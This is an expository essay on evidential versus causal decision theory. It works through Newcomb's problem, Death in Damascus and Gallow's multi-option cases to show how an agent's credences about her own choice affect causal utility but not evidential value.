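# Beliefs about your own choice in evidential and causal decision theory

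## Two ways to value an act

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when you are not certain what your choice will lead to. Philosophers who work on it fall into two main camps. Evidential decision theorists, or evidentialists, rank acts by how good you would expect things to be if you learned that you had performed them. Causal decision theorists, or causalists, rank acts by how much good you expect them to bring about. The two rankings are the same for most everyday choices.

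Evidentialists and causalists also disagree about whether your expectation of what you will do should affect what you should do. Causalists think it can, while evidentialists think it should play no part. Suppose you walk into a restaurant nearly sure that you will order the fish. Ordinarily this expectation seems irrelevant to your choice, since the merits of the fish do not depend on it. But suppose that somebody has tried to predict your order and has set today's prices to suit the prediction. Your guess about the prices now rests partly on your guess about what you will order, so it is less obvious that your expectation is irrelevant.

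### Credences, states and payoffs

Evidential and causal decision theory describe a decision in the same terms. Your menu is the set of options open to you. Your credence in a claim is your degree of belief in it, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences obey the rules of probability, so if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, your credences in them add up to 1.

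A credence need not come from a record of frequencies. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory*, a short book defending the evidential view, gives the example of the horse Red Cadeaux, which had never run the Melbourne Cup before 2011. A punter could still be 75% confident that Red Cadeaux would win and 25% confident that a rival, Dunaden, would. Suppose the punter values a winning bet on Red Cadeaux at 8, a winning bet on Dunaden at 10, and a losing bet at 0. These numbers are payoffs, which measure how much the punter values the result of a given act in given circumstances. Weighting each winning payoff by the credence that the horse will win gives 6 for a bet on Red Cadeaux and 2.5 for a bet on Dunaden, so the punter should back Red Cadeaux. Evidentialists and causalists do the same calculation here, because a small bet neither changes the race nor provides evidence about it.

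The circumstances in such a sum should be states, where a state K is a way the world might be that your act cannot influence. Suppose a student instead divides the future into "I pass the exam" and "I fail it". She might notice that studying is wasted effort in either event and conclude that she should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Causal Decision Theory* explains that she forgets that studying raises her chance of passing. Because studying has this influence, passing is not a state for her. One state is that she would pass the exam only if she studied, since nothing she does tonight will change how hard the exam is or how much she already knows.

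With these terms in place, the evidential value of an act A is

V(A) = the sum, over every state K, of P(K given A) × payoff(A, K)

and its causal utility is

U(A) = the sum, over every state K, of P(K) × payoff(A, K).

Here P(K given A) is your credence in state K on the supposition that you do A, and P(K) is your credence in K before you have chosen. V(A) is the average payoff of A weighted by how likely each state is if you do A, and U(A) is the average payoff of A weighted by how likely you now think each state is. Evidentialists tell you to pick an act with the highest V, and causalists tell you to pick an act with the highest U. The two formulas differ only in their weights, so the theories cannot disagree if no available act is evidence for or against any state. They can disagree only if some act is a sign of a state that it does nothing to produce.

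### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* uses a version with small sums. You are on a game show with two boxes, Less and More, and may take exactly one. Earlier, somebody predicted your choice. If the prediction was Less, the producers put $100 in Less and $110 in More. If it was More, they left Less empty and put $10 in More. Given that you take a particular box, there is a 90% chance that the predictor foresaw that choice, however you deliberated beforehand. Nothing you do now changes what the boxes hold. Assume that you care only about the money and value each extra dollar equally.

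| | Prediction: Less | Prediction: More |
|---|---|---|
| Take Less | $100 | $0 |
| Take More | $110 | $10 |

The two predictions are the states. On the supposition that you take Less, you are 90% sure that the predictor expected Less, and on the supposition that you take More, you are only 10% sure of it. So

V(Less) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

V(More) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20

and evidentialists take Less by a wide margin.

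The causal utility of each act depends on q = P(K), your present credence that the prediction was Less. U(Less) is 100q, and U(More) is 110q + 10(1 − q), or 100q + 10. If q is 0.5, the utilities are 50 and 60; if q is 0.9, they are 90 and 100. More has the higher utility by $10 at every value of q because it pays $10 extra in each column of the table. Decision theorists say that More dominates Less, and causalists take More.

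### Less or More?

Ahmed sums up the evidential theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." You would rather learn that you were about to take Less than More, because people who take Less usually find $100. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* quotes Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its classic form, as saying that there is no effective difference between preferring something as a news item and as an act, "for you make the news".

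The track record also favours Less. If a thousand people take Less, about 900 of them leave with $100 and the rest with nothing, an average of $90. If a thousand people take More, about 900 leave with $10 and the rest with $110, an average of $20. You know this before you choose, money is all you want, and you can put yourself in whichever group you like. Evidentialists find it hard to see what a theory of practical rationality is for if it sends you to the poorer group. They can add that their formula needs no notion of cause. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, counts this as a real advantage, since philosophers understand probabilistic dependence much better than they understand causation. (The definition of a state above does mention influence, but an evidentialist can drop that restriction and get the same V from any division of the possibilities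 that is fine enough to fix the payoffs.)

Causalists respond to the point about track records by comparing the options each group had. Most people who took Less were choosing between $100 and $110, so they gave up $10. Most people who took More were choosing between nothing and $10, and they took the $10. Nobody in either group could have done better by taking Less. Schwarz compares this to air travel, where business class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but it does not follow that you should fly business class to get rich.

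Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, argued that this exchange ends in a standoff, although he was a causalist himself. Causalists hold that a good enough predictor can reserve the riches for irrational people. Lewis tried to make evidentialists concede this too, by describing a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for exactly those people he expects to choose against evidential value. Lewis showed that this story contradicts itself. Once you believe the announcement, the choice that goes with the million has the higher evidential value, so it cannot also be the choice against evidential value. An evidentialist can miss the reward by surprise, but she can never foresee, while choosing, that it goes with the option she considers irrational. She can therefore consistently treat foreseeable poverty as a sign of error, and the causalist can still deny that it is one. Bales, in *Richness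 and rationality* (2018), also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the matter.

Causalists also argue that, before you learn the prediction, you already know what a better informed version of you would want. Whichever prediction you learned had been made, even an evidentialist would then advise you to take More. Gallow illustrates this in *Escaping the Cycle*. You are playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see into the boxes but may not say what he sees. He begs you to take More, as he would whatever he saw, but an evidentialist takes Less. Suppose the producers now allow Oliver to tell you the contents, and threaten to take $60 from him if you refuse to listen. An evidentialist refuses, because she expects that if she listens she will take More, which she values at $20, and that if she refuses she will take Less, which she values at $90, or $30 after the penalty.

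This looks bad because, as the table shows, refusing costs Oliver $70 whatever the prediction was. If the prediction was Less, listening gets him $110 and refusing gets him $40. If it was More, listening gets him $10 and refusing leaves him $60 in debt. Still, an evidentialist can reply that Olivers whose guardians refuse end up with $30 on average, while those whose guardians listen end up with $20. Anyone already persuaded by the track record may keep their view here too. I think the example makes the evidentialist's position more uncomfortable but doesn't give her a reason that her own standard requires her to accept.

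Game shows with reliable predictors are rare, but the same structure can arise whenever an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Schwarz gives the payoffs as 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer without smoking. If your credence in cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you do not, smoking has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining has one of −2. But smoking makes the outcome better by 1 whether or not you have the gene. Stalnaker wrote in his *Letter to David Lewis* (1980) that "only an ostrich" would count this kind of bad news as a reason, because abstaining would change your evidence but not the facts.

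Some evidentialists deny that their theory has this result. They point out that the gene works through a desire that you can feel. Once you have noticed the desire, or its absence, you have all the evidence about the gene that your behaviour could give you. Your credence in cancer is then the same given either act, so V favours smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, the tickle being the felt desire. In *Managing the News*, Gallow accepts that the defence sometimes works but gives reasons why it will not always work. You may lack access to your own desires, or you may not know exactly how they will produce your choice. You may also choose without reflecting, in which case there is no inner evidence to take into account. The defence does not work in the game with Less and More, because the predictor's 90% accuracy holds however you deliberated, so taking Less is just as informative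 after you notice that you lean towards it.

### Where the theories came from

Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The physicist William Newcomb had devised his puzzle a few years earlier, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) as a conflict between the dominance principle and maximising expected utility. In the original game, a transparent box holds $1,000, an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. "One-boxers" correspond to people who take Less, and "two-boxers" to people who take More.

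In a letter of May 1972, Stalnaker proposed an early causal formula, which weights each outcome by your credence that it would come about if you performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal and introduced the letters V, for value as news, and U, for usefulness in reaching your goals. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, who gave the formula for U above, then moved the causal part of the theory into the description of the states, so that ordinary credences could serve as weights. These versions differ in what they assume about statements of the form "if I did this, that would happen", but Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that they assign the same utilities under fairly mild assumptions.

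Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

Skyrms's and Lewis's formula requires a value for P(K), which in Gallow's game depends on how confident you are, before choosing, that the prediction was Less. You know that the predictor is usually right, so a sensible answer depends on which box you expect to take. P(K) may therefore contain a prediction of your own act, whereas P(K given A) already supposes that you perform A. With Less and More, changing P(K) raises or lowers both causal utilities together, and the $10 gap between them does not change.

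## Why evidential value ignores how likely you are to act

Causal utility weights each payoff by P(K), your present credence in a state. You will perform exactly one act on your menu, so you can work out P(K) by taking your credence in K given each act and averaging the results, with your act credences as the weights:

P(K) = the sum, over every act B on the menu, of P(K given B) × P(B).

Causalists and evidentialists both accept this equation, because it follows from the rules of probability. In the game with Less and More, let p be your credence that you will take Less. Your credence that the prediction was Less is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8p. This is 0.18 if you are fairly sure that you will take More (p = 0.1), and 0.82 if p = 0.9.

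### Deriving the difference

Put this sum in place of P(K) in the formula for U(A), and group together the terms that belong to the same act B. The result is

U(A) = the sum, over every act B, of P(B) × U_B(A),

where

U_B(A) = the sum, over every state K, of P(K given B) × payoff(A, K).

Gallow describes U_B(A) as the utility of A from the perspective you would occupy if you had learned only that you had chosen B. The subscript B is the act you expect to perform, and A is the act you are evaluating. So U_Less(More) is the causal utility of taking More for someone who is sure she will take Less. She would want this number if she wondered whether taking Less would be a mistake.

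The formula for V(A) weights payoffs by P(K given A). That is the formula for U_B(A) with A itself in place of B, so

V(A) = U_A(A).

The main difference between the two quantities is that only U(A) contains your act credences. U(A) is an average over all the acts you might perform, weighted by those credences, and V(A) is a single item in that average. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, reaches the same identity from the other direction by showing that an act's causal utility equals its evidential value once you learn that you will perform it. Joyce (1999), in *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a more general equation of Fishburn's, which averages an act's utility over any set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. The equation for U(A) above is the case in which the hypotheses are your possible acts.

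### The causal numbers move and the evidential ones do not

U_B(A) has four values for Less and More. For example, someone who is sure of taking Less is 90% sure that More contains $110 and 10% sure that it contains $10, so U_Less(More) = 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 10 = 100.

| | Sure you will take Less | Sure you will take More |
|---|---|---|
| Causal utility of Less | 90 | 10 |
| Causal utility of More | 100 | 20 |

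Evidentialists compare the 90 at the top left with the 20 at the bottom right. Causalists average along each row, giving the left column a weight of p and the right column a weight of 1 − p:

U(Less) = 90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p

U(More) = 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| U(Less) | 18 | 82 |
| U(More) | 28 | 92 |
| V(Less) | 90 | 90 |
| V(More) | 20 | 20 |

The causal utilities of Less and More both rise by 64 as you become more confident that you will take Less, so More stays $10 ahead. The evidential values do not change.

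The four numbers also show why evidentialists prefer Less by 70. If you are sure of taking Less, taking it is worth 10 less to you than taking More. But taking More is worth 80 more to somebody sure of taking Less than to somebody sure of taking More, because the first person expects the boxes to hold more money. Evidentialists count both the loss of 10 and the gain of 80. Causalists count only the loss, since your choice does not change what is in the boxes. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, says that an evidentialist "pre-conditionalizes" on each act, meaning that she updates her credences on the act before she values it. She therefore uses different credences to value Less and More, while a causalist uses her current credences for both.

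In Newcomb's problem, the option More pays more whichever prediction was made, so its causal utility is higher however likely you think you are to choose it. Fusco, following Joyce, points out that this is unusual. In her example, you live in Hoboken and can either stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor whom you trust completely has left you $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Let s be your credence that you will go. The causal utility of staying is 10(1 − s) and that of going is 15s. If s is 0.25, staying is better, by 7.5 to 3.75. If s is 0.75, going is better, by 11.25 to 2.5. The order switches at 0.4. The evidential values are 10 for staying and 15 for going whatever s is, so an evidentialist takes the bus even if she began by expecting to stay.

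### Jeffrey's rule

These calculations varied your act credences but held your credences about the predictor's accuracy fixed. This assumes that P(K given A) stays the same for every act A and state K as act credences change. V(A) depends only on these conditional credences and the payoffs, so under this assumption it cannot change. If the conditional credences did change, V(A) could change too.

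Richard Jeffrey's rule for changing credences shows what the assumption involves. The more familiar rule, conditionalization, applies when you become certain of something. If you learn B and nothing else, you adopt the credences you previously had given B. Jeffrey thought that experience often changes our credences without making us certain of any statement that we could offer as the evidence. Jeffrey (1999), in the online chapter *Decision*, recalls an encounter with New York's Mayor Dinkins on Broadway. He and his wife noticed police and cameramen and became steadily more confident about who the man was, but they could not have listed the sensations that persuaded them. For such cases Jeffrey proposed this rule, in which the Bs are possibilities of which exactly one is true:

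new P(K) = the sum, over every B, of old P(K given B) × new P(B).

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, explains that the rule is appropriate whenever the change leaves your credences given each B the same, a condition called rigidity. He allows that the change may come from reflection or deliberation as well as observation, so the Bs can be your own acts. Suppose you start with p at 0.1 and, after thinking about the track record, come to favor Less, so that p rises to 0.9. You have learned nothing about the predictor, but your credence that the prediction was Less should now be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A change in your plans therefore changes both causal utilities.

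Jeffrey thought decisions ordinarily work this way. He wrote that a decision-maker regards the probabilities of her options as "inputs, driving the mechanism, not driven by it", and the value of each act then stays constant throughout deliberation. In Gallow's game, the predictor's fixed 90% accuracy guarantees that these values stay constant. But Bradley warns that the most common exceptions to rigidity involve actions.

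When p changes, your credences in states given acts have to stay fixed, but your credences in acts given states must change. If p is 0.1, your credence that you will take Less given that the predictor expected it is 0.09/0.18, or one half. If p is 0.9, it is 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. Jeffrey uses this fact to criticise the way people set up Newcomb problems. If a story specifies your credences in both directions, it also fixes how likely you are to perform each act. Suppose you were 90% sure of a correct prediction given either act, and also 90% sure that you would take Less given that the predictor expected it. Then p would have to be 0.5, and you could not become more confident of either act without changing one of the credences the story specifies. Gallow specifies only your credences given each act, which leaves p free to vary.

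### Measuring good news from a moving zero

In a sense, even evidential value seems to depend on act credences. Learning that you will take Less would be a pleasant surprise if you expected to take More, but it would hardly be news if you already expected to take Less. Jeffrey often measured value in a way that reflects this. He gave the value 0 to anything you are already certain of, so that an act's value is how much better or worse it is than what you currently expect.

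When p is 0.1, you expect 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27 from the game. Less is 63 above this and More is 7 below it. When p is 0.9, you expect 83, so Less is only 7 above and More is 63 below. Less is still 70 better than More. Bradley gives a general formula for this kind of preference change. If your credences in the members of a set of possibilities change while your credences given each of them stay fixed, you subtract the same constant from the value of every member. Here the constant is 56, the increase in what you expect from the game. He gives the example of a lecturer who would much rather teach an advanced course in decision theory than an introductory course in logic. If she hears which course her head of department has in mind for her, that should not affect how much she prefers the advanced course.

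Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, discussed what happens to an act's value after you learn that you will perform it. According to Schwarz, Jeffrey held that this depends on the choice of scale. If you keep the value of every fully specified outcome fixed, the act keeps its old value. If you instead assign value 0 to anything certain, the act's value becomes 0 and all other values shift to match. Schwarz thinks arguing about which scale is correct would be as pointless as arguing about whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. V(A) in the tables above uses the first scale, which makes it easier to see that the comparison between acts has not changed.

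### Options you are certain not to take

A more serious difficulty arises when your credence in an act is exactly 0. Many authors define conditional credence as a ratio:

P(K given A) = P(K and A) / P(A).

Fusco adopts this definition and notes that it gives no value when P(A) is 0. Suppose you are certain you will take More. Then your credence that you will take Less is 0, and so is your credence that you will take Less and the predictor expected it. The ratio is 0/0, so V(Less) is undefined and an evidentialist has nothing to compare with the 20 she expects from More. Causalists do not have this problem here. An act with credence 0 adds nothing to the average, so U(Less) is 10 and U(More) is 20.

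This would be an embarrassing exception for evidentialists, because an agent's credences about her own acts would then affect the advice she gets. She could say that Less was better while she gave it a credence of one in a million, but once she was sure that she was about to take More, she could not say so and would have no advice.

The usual remedy is to treat conditional credence as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of other credences. P(K given A) is then your opinion about K on the supposition that you do A. It still has to satisfy the equation P(K and A) = P(K given A) × P(A), so it equals the ratio whenever P(A) is above 0. When P(A) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever P(K given A) is, so your conditional credence can remain at 0.9. Jeffrey treats conditional probability this way in *Decision* when he discusses a version of the smoking gene case. He sets the probability of cancer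 given the bad form of the gene at 0.2, and says that it stays at 0.2 even if the probability of having the bad form is 0.

The remedy is plausible because we often have firm opinions about things we are certain not to do. You may be certain that you will not put your hand in a fire and still be confident that it would burn you if you did. In Gallow's game the 0.9 comes from what you know about the predictor, and you still know it after you make up your mind. Continuity also supports 0.9. While p is above 0, the ratio 0.9p/p equals 0.9 however small p becomes, and it would be strange for your opinion to vanish when p reaches 0. Jeffrey also appeals to continuity to say how good or bad the acts are at the moment of decision.

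Taking conditional credence as basic also helps if you want to change your mind. Bradley notes that you can reverse a change made by Jeffrey's rule so long as the credences involved stay above 0. If p has fallen to 0 and then rises again, you need P(K given Less) to work out your new credences with the rule. You can get it if conditional credence is basic, but not from the ratio.

Treating conditional credence as basic has a limit. When P(A) is 0, any number satisfies the equation, so the rules of probability do not determine which one to use. If you had no idea how a predictor treats an option you were certain to avoid, this remedy would allow you to have an opinion but would not give you a reason for it. For evidential advice to be independent of act credences all the way down to 0, you need evidence about what would be true if you did the act, which the standard cases supply.

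### Having act credences without using them

An evidentialist can still have credences about her own acts. She may be 90% sure that she will take Less, just as she may be 90% sure that it will rain. The derivation shows only that if her conditional credences are fixed, changing her credences about her acts does not change the evidential value of any act on her menu.

In Jeffrey's theory she does have such credences. He treats acts as propositions and assigns them probabilities, as he does propositions about the rest of the world. He also expects the probabilities of acts to change during deliberation, since the chosen act ends up with a probability near 1. These probabilities even affect some of her values. In *Decision*, the value of "A or B", when A and B cannot both be true, is the average of their separate values, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true. So the news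 that she will play the game has a value of 27 if she thinks she will probably take More and 83 if she thinks she will probably take Less. If a friend offered to buy her place on the show for $50, she would need to predict her own choice to know whether to sell.

Once she is choosing between the boxes on the show, she can leave that prediction out of the calculation. If conditional credence is basic, V(Less) is 90 and V(More) is 20 even if she has no credence about which box she will take. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deliberating can have such a credence. The dispute matters more to causalists, because they need the prediction to calculate U(A).

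## When a new option changes the causal ranking of the old ones

### Death in Damascus

A causalist can ignore her act credences in Newcomb's problem, but Gibbard and Harper also described a problem in which she cannot. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, but Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised in Damascus because he knew he was to find the man in Aleppo.

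Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death follows an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. The book lists one city for tomorrow, and the man will die if and only if he is in that city. Staying in Damascus would therefore be strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and going to Aleppo would be strong evidence that it lists Aleppo.

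Count survival as 10 and death as 0, and let the book be right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses.

| | Sure he will stay in Damascus | Sure he will go to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Causal utility of Damascus | 1 | 9 |
| Causal utility of Aleppo | 9 | 1 |

If d is his credence that he will stay in Damascus, U(Damascus) is 9 − 8d and U(Aleppo) is 1 + 8d. Damascus is better by 7 to 3 at d = 0.25, and Aleppo is better by 7 to 3 at d = 0.75. Both cities have an evidential value of 1 whatever d is, so an evidentialist is indifferent between them.

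In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) describes how the man deliberates. If he thinks Death will probably be in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer and he starts to expect that he will go there. But then he thinks it more likely that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer, and so on. Armendt argues that, under plausible assumptions about how the man adjusts his credences, he will eventually settle at d = 0.5. Both cities then have a utility of 5, and he has to break the tie.

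The two cities tie at d = 1/2 only because they are alike. Armendt mentions versions in which the man has some reason not to travel. If the camel costs him 1, U(Aleppo) drops to 8d and the cities tie at d = 9/16. The evidential value of Damascus is then 1 and that of Aleppo is 0, so an evidentialist stays in Damascus whatever he expected to do, while a causalist's choice still depends on d.

On some theories, what you ought to do, given your beliefs, can depend on what you believe you will do. Hare and Hedden (2015) call this feature Decision Dependence in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. The more the man expects to go to Aleppo, the worse Aleppo looks to him, and Gallow calls decisions like this self-undermining. In Fusco's example of the free bus, expecting to go to Secaucus made Secaucus look better, and Gallow calls decisions of this kind self-reinforcing.

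### When act credences make no difference

Whether act credences can change the ranking of two acts X and Y depends on their causal utilities from each of the perspectives you might occupy. Subtracting one average from the other gives

U(X) − U(Y) = the sum, over every act B on the menu, of P(B) × [U_B(X) − U_B(Y)].

The number in brackets is X's lead over Y for someone who is sure she will do B. The causal ranking of X and Y is the same for all act credences exactly when this lead has the same sign for every available act. If the lead is positive for every act, X ranks above Y whatever your act credences are, because an average of positive numbers is positive. If it is positive for one act and negative for another, someone confident enough that she will do the first ranks X above Y, and someone confident enough that she will do the second does the reverse.

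More scores 10 higher than Less whichever box you are sure of taking, so that ranking passes the test. The ranking of Aleppo and Damascus fails because Aleppo scores 8 higher when the man is sure he will stay and 8 lower when he is sure he will go.

Suppose X and Y are your only options, and X would have the higher causal utility whichever you chose. Gallow uses the name "Minimal CDT" (CDT is short for causal decision theory) for the principle that you must then choose X. He accepts this principle but rejects the stronger standard causal rule, partly because its advice shifts with act credences. Several other critics of the standard rule also accept Minimal CDT, as do some of the rule's defenders, including Skyrms and Joyce.

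A third option, C, adds the perspective of someone sure of choosing C. Causal decision theory might rank X above Y both for someone sure of choosing X and for someone sure of choosing Y, but below Y for someone sure of choosing C. The principle for two-option decisions then gives you the right ranking of X and Y when C is unavailable, but not necessarily when it is available.

A new option cannot make a causalist rank Y above X if X pays more than Y in every state, because X then has the higher expected payoff whatever you believe about the state. For example, opening a third box would not make a causalist rank Less above More if the producers always put more money in More than in Less, even when they expect you to take the third box. The ranking can reverse only if Y pays more than X in at least one state.

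### How much credence a new option needs

While an option is closed, you are certain that you will not take it. Once it opens, you will usually give it some credence, and your credences in the other acts have to fall to make room. The simplest assumption is that they fall in proportion. If C gets credence c, each old act keeps a share 1 − c of the credence it had, and

new lead = (1 − c) × old lead + c × lead given C,

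where "lead given C" is U_C(X) − U_C(Y). Suppose X was ahead by g before C opened, and someone sure of C would put Y ahead by h. The order then reverses when c is greater than g/(g + h).

The formula assumes that adding C does not change the payoffs of X and Y, or your credences in states given those acts. If you learned something about the predictor from being offered C, evidential values could change as well. Under the formula's assumption, C affects the ranking only because you think you might take it, so an option so bad that you are certain to refuse it has no effect.

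Even an option you might well take may be unable to reverse the order of the others. *Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog, discusses Ahmed's version of the Damascus story, in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city. Death cannot predict how the coin will land. If the man is sure he will toss it, he has no idea which city is in the book, so each city has a causal utility of 5. The coin can therefore narrow the gap between the cities but cannot reverse their order. Suppose he starts at d = 0.75, with Aleppo ahead by 7 to 3. If he then gives tossing the coin a credence of one half, lowering his credences in the two cities proportionally, Aleppo is ahead by only 6 to 4.

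Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a commuter in a similar position. She can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies. Because commuters think alike, taking one highway is evidence that the other is the fast one. Spencer and Wells also give a version with money, in which you can take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor expected you to take one box, she put $100 in the other. If she expected you to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. The more you expect to take the envelope, the closer together the causal utilities of the boxes become. The envelope never has the highest causal utility, because the two boxes contain $100 between them, so at least one must have a causal utility of $50 or more. Spencer and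 Wells think you should take the envelope anyway, and they conclude that the standard causal rule is wrong.

### Utility Cycle

Gallow's Utility Cycle is a case in which adding an option can reverse the ranking of the old ones. You may take one of three boxes, A, B and C. A predictor has put $100 in one box and a bill for $100 in another, depending on which choice she expected you to make.

| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: C |
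|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Given that you take a particular box, there is an 80% chance that she predicted that choice and a 10% chance that she predicted each of the others. For someone who is sure of taking A, the causal utility of B is 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 70. The other values are calculated the same way.

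| | Sure you will take A | Sure you will take B | Sure you will take C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal utility of A | 0 | −70 | 70 |
| Causal utility of B | 70 | 0 | −70 |
| Causal utility of C | −70 | 70 | 0 |

When C is removed, the first two columns do not change, because Gallow stipulates that there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected you to take C. B is still 70 higher than A in both columns, so a causalist must take B.

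When C is available again, the third column matters too, and there A leads B by 140. If c is your credence that you will take C, then

U(B) − U(A) = 70(1 − c) − 140c = 70(1 − 3c).

B is ahead of A until c reaches 1/3, then A is ahead. This doesn't assume that the credence in C comes proportionally from A and B, because B's lead is the same whether you are sure of A or sure of B.

| | C closed | Credences 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 in A, B, C | Credences 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 in A, B, C |
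|---|---|---|---|
| U(B) − U(A) | 70 | 28 | −35 |
| V(B) − V(A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the credences in the last column, someone who kept her ranking from the smaller menu would choose B and give up 35 in causal utility.

No rule for predicting your own choices can preserve all three two-box rankings in Utility Cycle. By the same reasoning as before, C beats B when they are the only two boxes, but stays ahead on the full menu only if your credence in A is below 1/3. Likewise, A beats C when they are the only two boxes, but stays ahead on the full menu only if your credence in B is below 1/3. Your three credences add up to 1, so they cannot all be below 1/3. Whatever you expect yourself to do, adding the third box therefore reverses at least one of the two-box rankings or turns it into a tie. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes causalists irrational.

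An evidentialist is indifferent among the boxes on every menu. She expects 0 from A, since a 10% chance of losing $100 cancels out a 10% chance of winning it, and the same is true of B and C. Her expected values are the diagonal entries of the second table. Adding C to the two-box menu gives the table a new row and column but does not change the diagonal entries for A and B.

### A duplicate option

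The two-box rankings in Utility Cycle run in a circle, but reversals can also arise without one, as in Gallow's other example, Fortunate Prediction. The boxes are F, F* and G. If the predictor expected you to take F or F*, she put $50 in each of those two boxes and nothing in G. If she expected you to take G, she put $60 in G and nothing in the others. The chance that she expected F or F* is 80% given that you take F, and also 80% given that you take F*. The chance that she expected G is 80% given that you take G.

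When F and G are the only options, the decision is self-reinforcing, because someone sure of choosing F values F at 40 and G at 12, while someone sure of choosing G values F at 10 and G at 48. If your credence in each choice is one half, the causal utilities are 25 for F and 30 for G, so a causalist chooses G.

Now suppose there is a third box, F*, which always has the same contents as F, and your credence that you will take each box is one third. F* offers nothing that F doesn't, but adding it raises your credence that you will take one of the F boxes from 1/2 to 2/3. That raises your credence that the predictor put the money there from 0.5 to 0.6. The causal utility of F therefore rises to 30 and that of G falls to 24, so a causalist may now take F.

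F has an evidential value of 40 and G has 48 on both menus. F* also has an evidential value of 40, so an evidentialist chooses G whether or not F* is available.

Further deliberation does not bring the causalist back to a single answer, because each choice looks better as you become more sure of it. Gallow points out that F remains permissible on the larger menu as your credence in F rises to 1, just as G remains the better choice on the smaller menu as your credence in G rises.

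### How should credence spread over a menu?

The result in Fortunate Prediction depends on how your credences change when F* becomes available. Gallow starts from the three-box menu and constructs the smaller one by conditioning on the proposition that you will take F or G, which preserves the ratio between your credences in F and G. Adding F* to the smaller menu therefore follows the proportional rule again, with F and G each losing credence in proportion to what it had.

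Economists who study choice probabilities have a standard example that counts against this rule. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then introduces a blue bus that differs only in colour, which does not matter to the commuter. If she is as likely to take the blue bus as the red one, and the ratio between driving and taking the red bus stays the same, each option now has a probability of 1/3, so adding the blue bus has made her less likely to drive. It seems more reasonable to expect her to still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

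F* is to F as the blue bus is to the red one. Suppose you start with a credence of one half in each of F and G, and then give F* a credence of one quarter. That quarter could come from F alone, from both boxes in proportion, or from G alone.

| | P(F) | P(F*) | P(G) | U(F) | U(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F* closed | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 30 |
| F* draws only on F | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 25 | 30 |
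| F* draws on F and G in proportion | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 28.75 | 25.5 |
| F* draws only on G | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 32.5 | 21 |

If F* takes credence only from F, your total credence in the F boxes does not change, and the order never reverses, however much credence F* gets. If it takes credence proportionally from F and G, G's lead of 5 becomes 5(1 − c) − 28c, or 5 − 33c, so the order reverses once c is greater than 5/33, or about 15%. If it takes credence only from G, half that much credence is enough to reverse the order. V(F) is 40 and V(G) is 48 in every row.

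The right rule depends on why you had your initial credences. If the commuter was unsure whether she would feel like driving, a second bus doesn't resolve that uncertainty, so it should take probability only from the first bus. But if she takes whichever vehicle she comes across first, a second bus makes her more likely to travel by bus. Similarly, your credence of one half in F might reflect uncertainty about how you will weigh $50 against $60, which the duplicate doesn't affect. Or you may know that you tend to grab a box more or less at random, in which case you are more likely to take an F box when two of the three boxes are F than when one of two is.

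Gallow's credences would also be well supported if records showed that half the players take F when there are two boxes and two thirds take F or F* when there are three, and you had no reason to think you were unusual. A careless rule for duplicates could not then explain the reversal.

Without such evidence, you might divide your credence equally among your options. The causal ranking would then depend on how you count them, but the evidential values would not. If you count three boxes, F has a causal utility of 30 and G has 24. If you count two kinds of box, and then split the first kind's share equally between its two boxes, F has 25 and G has 30.

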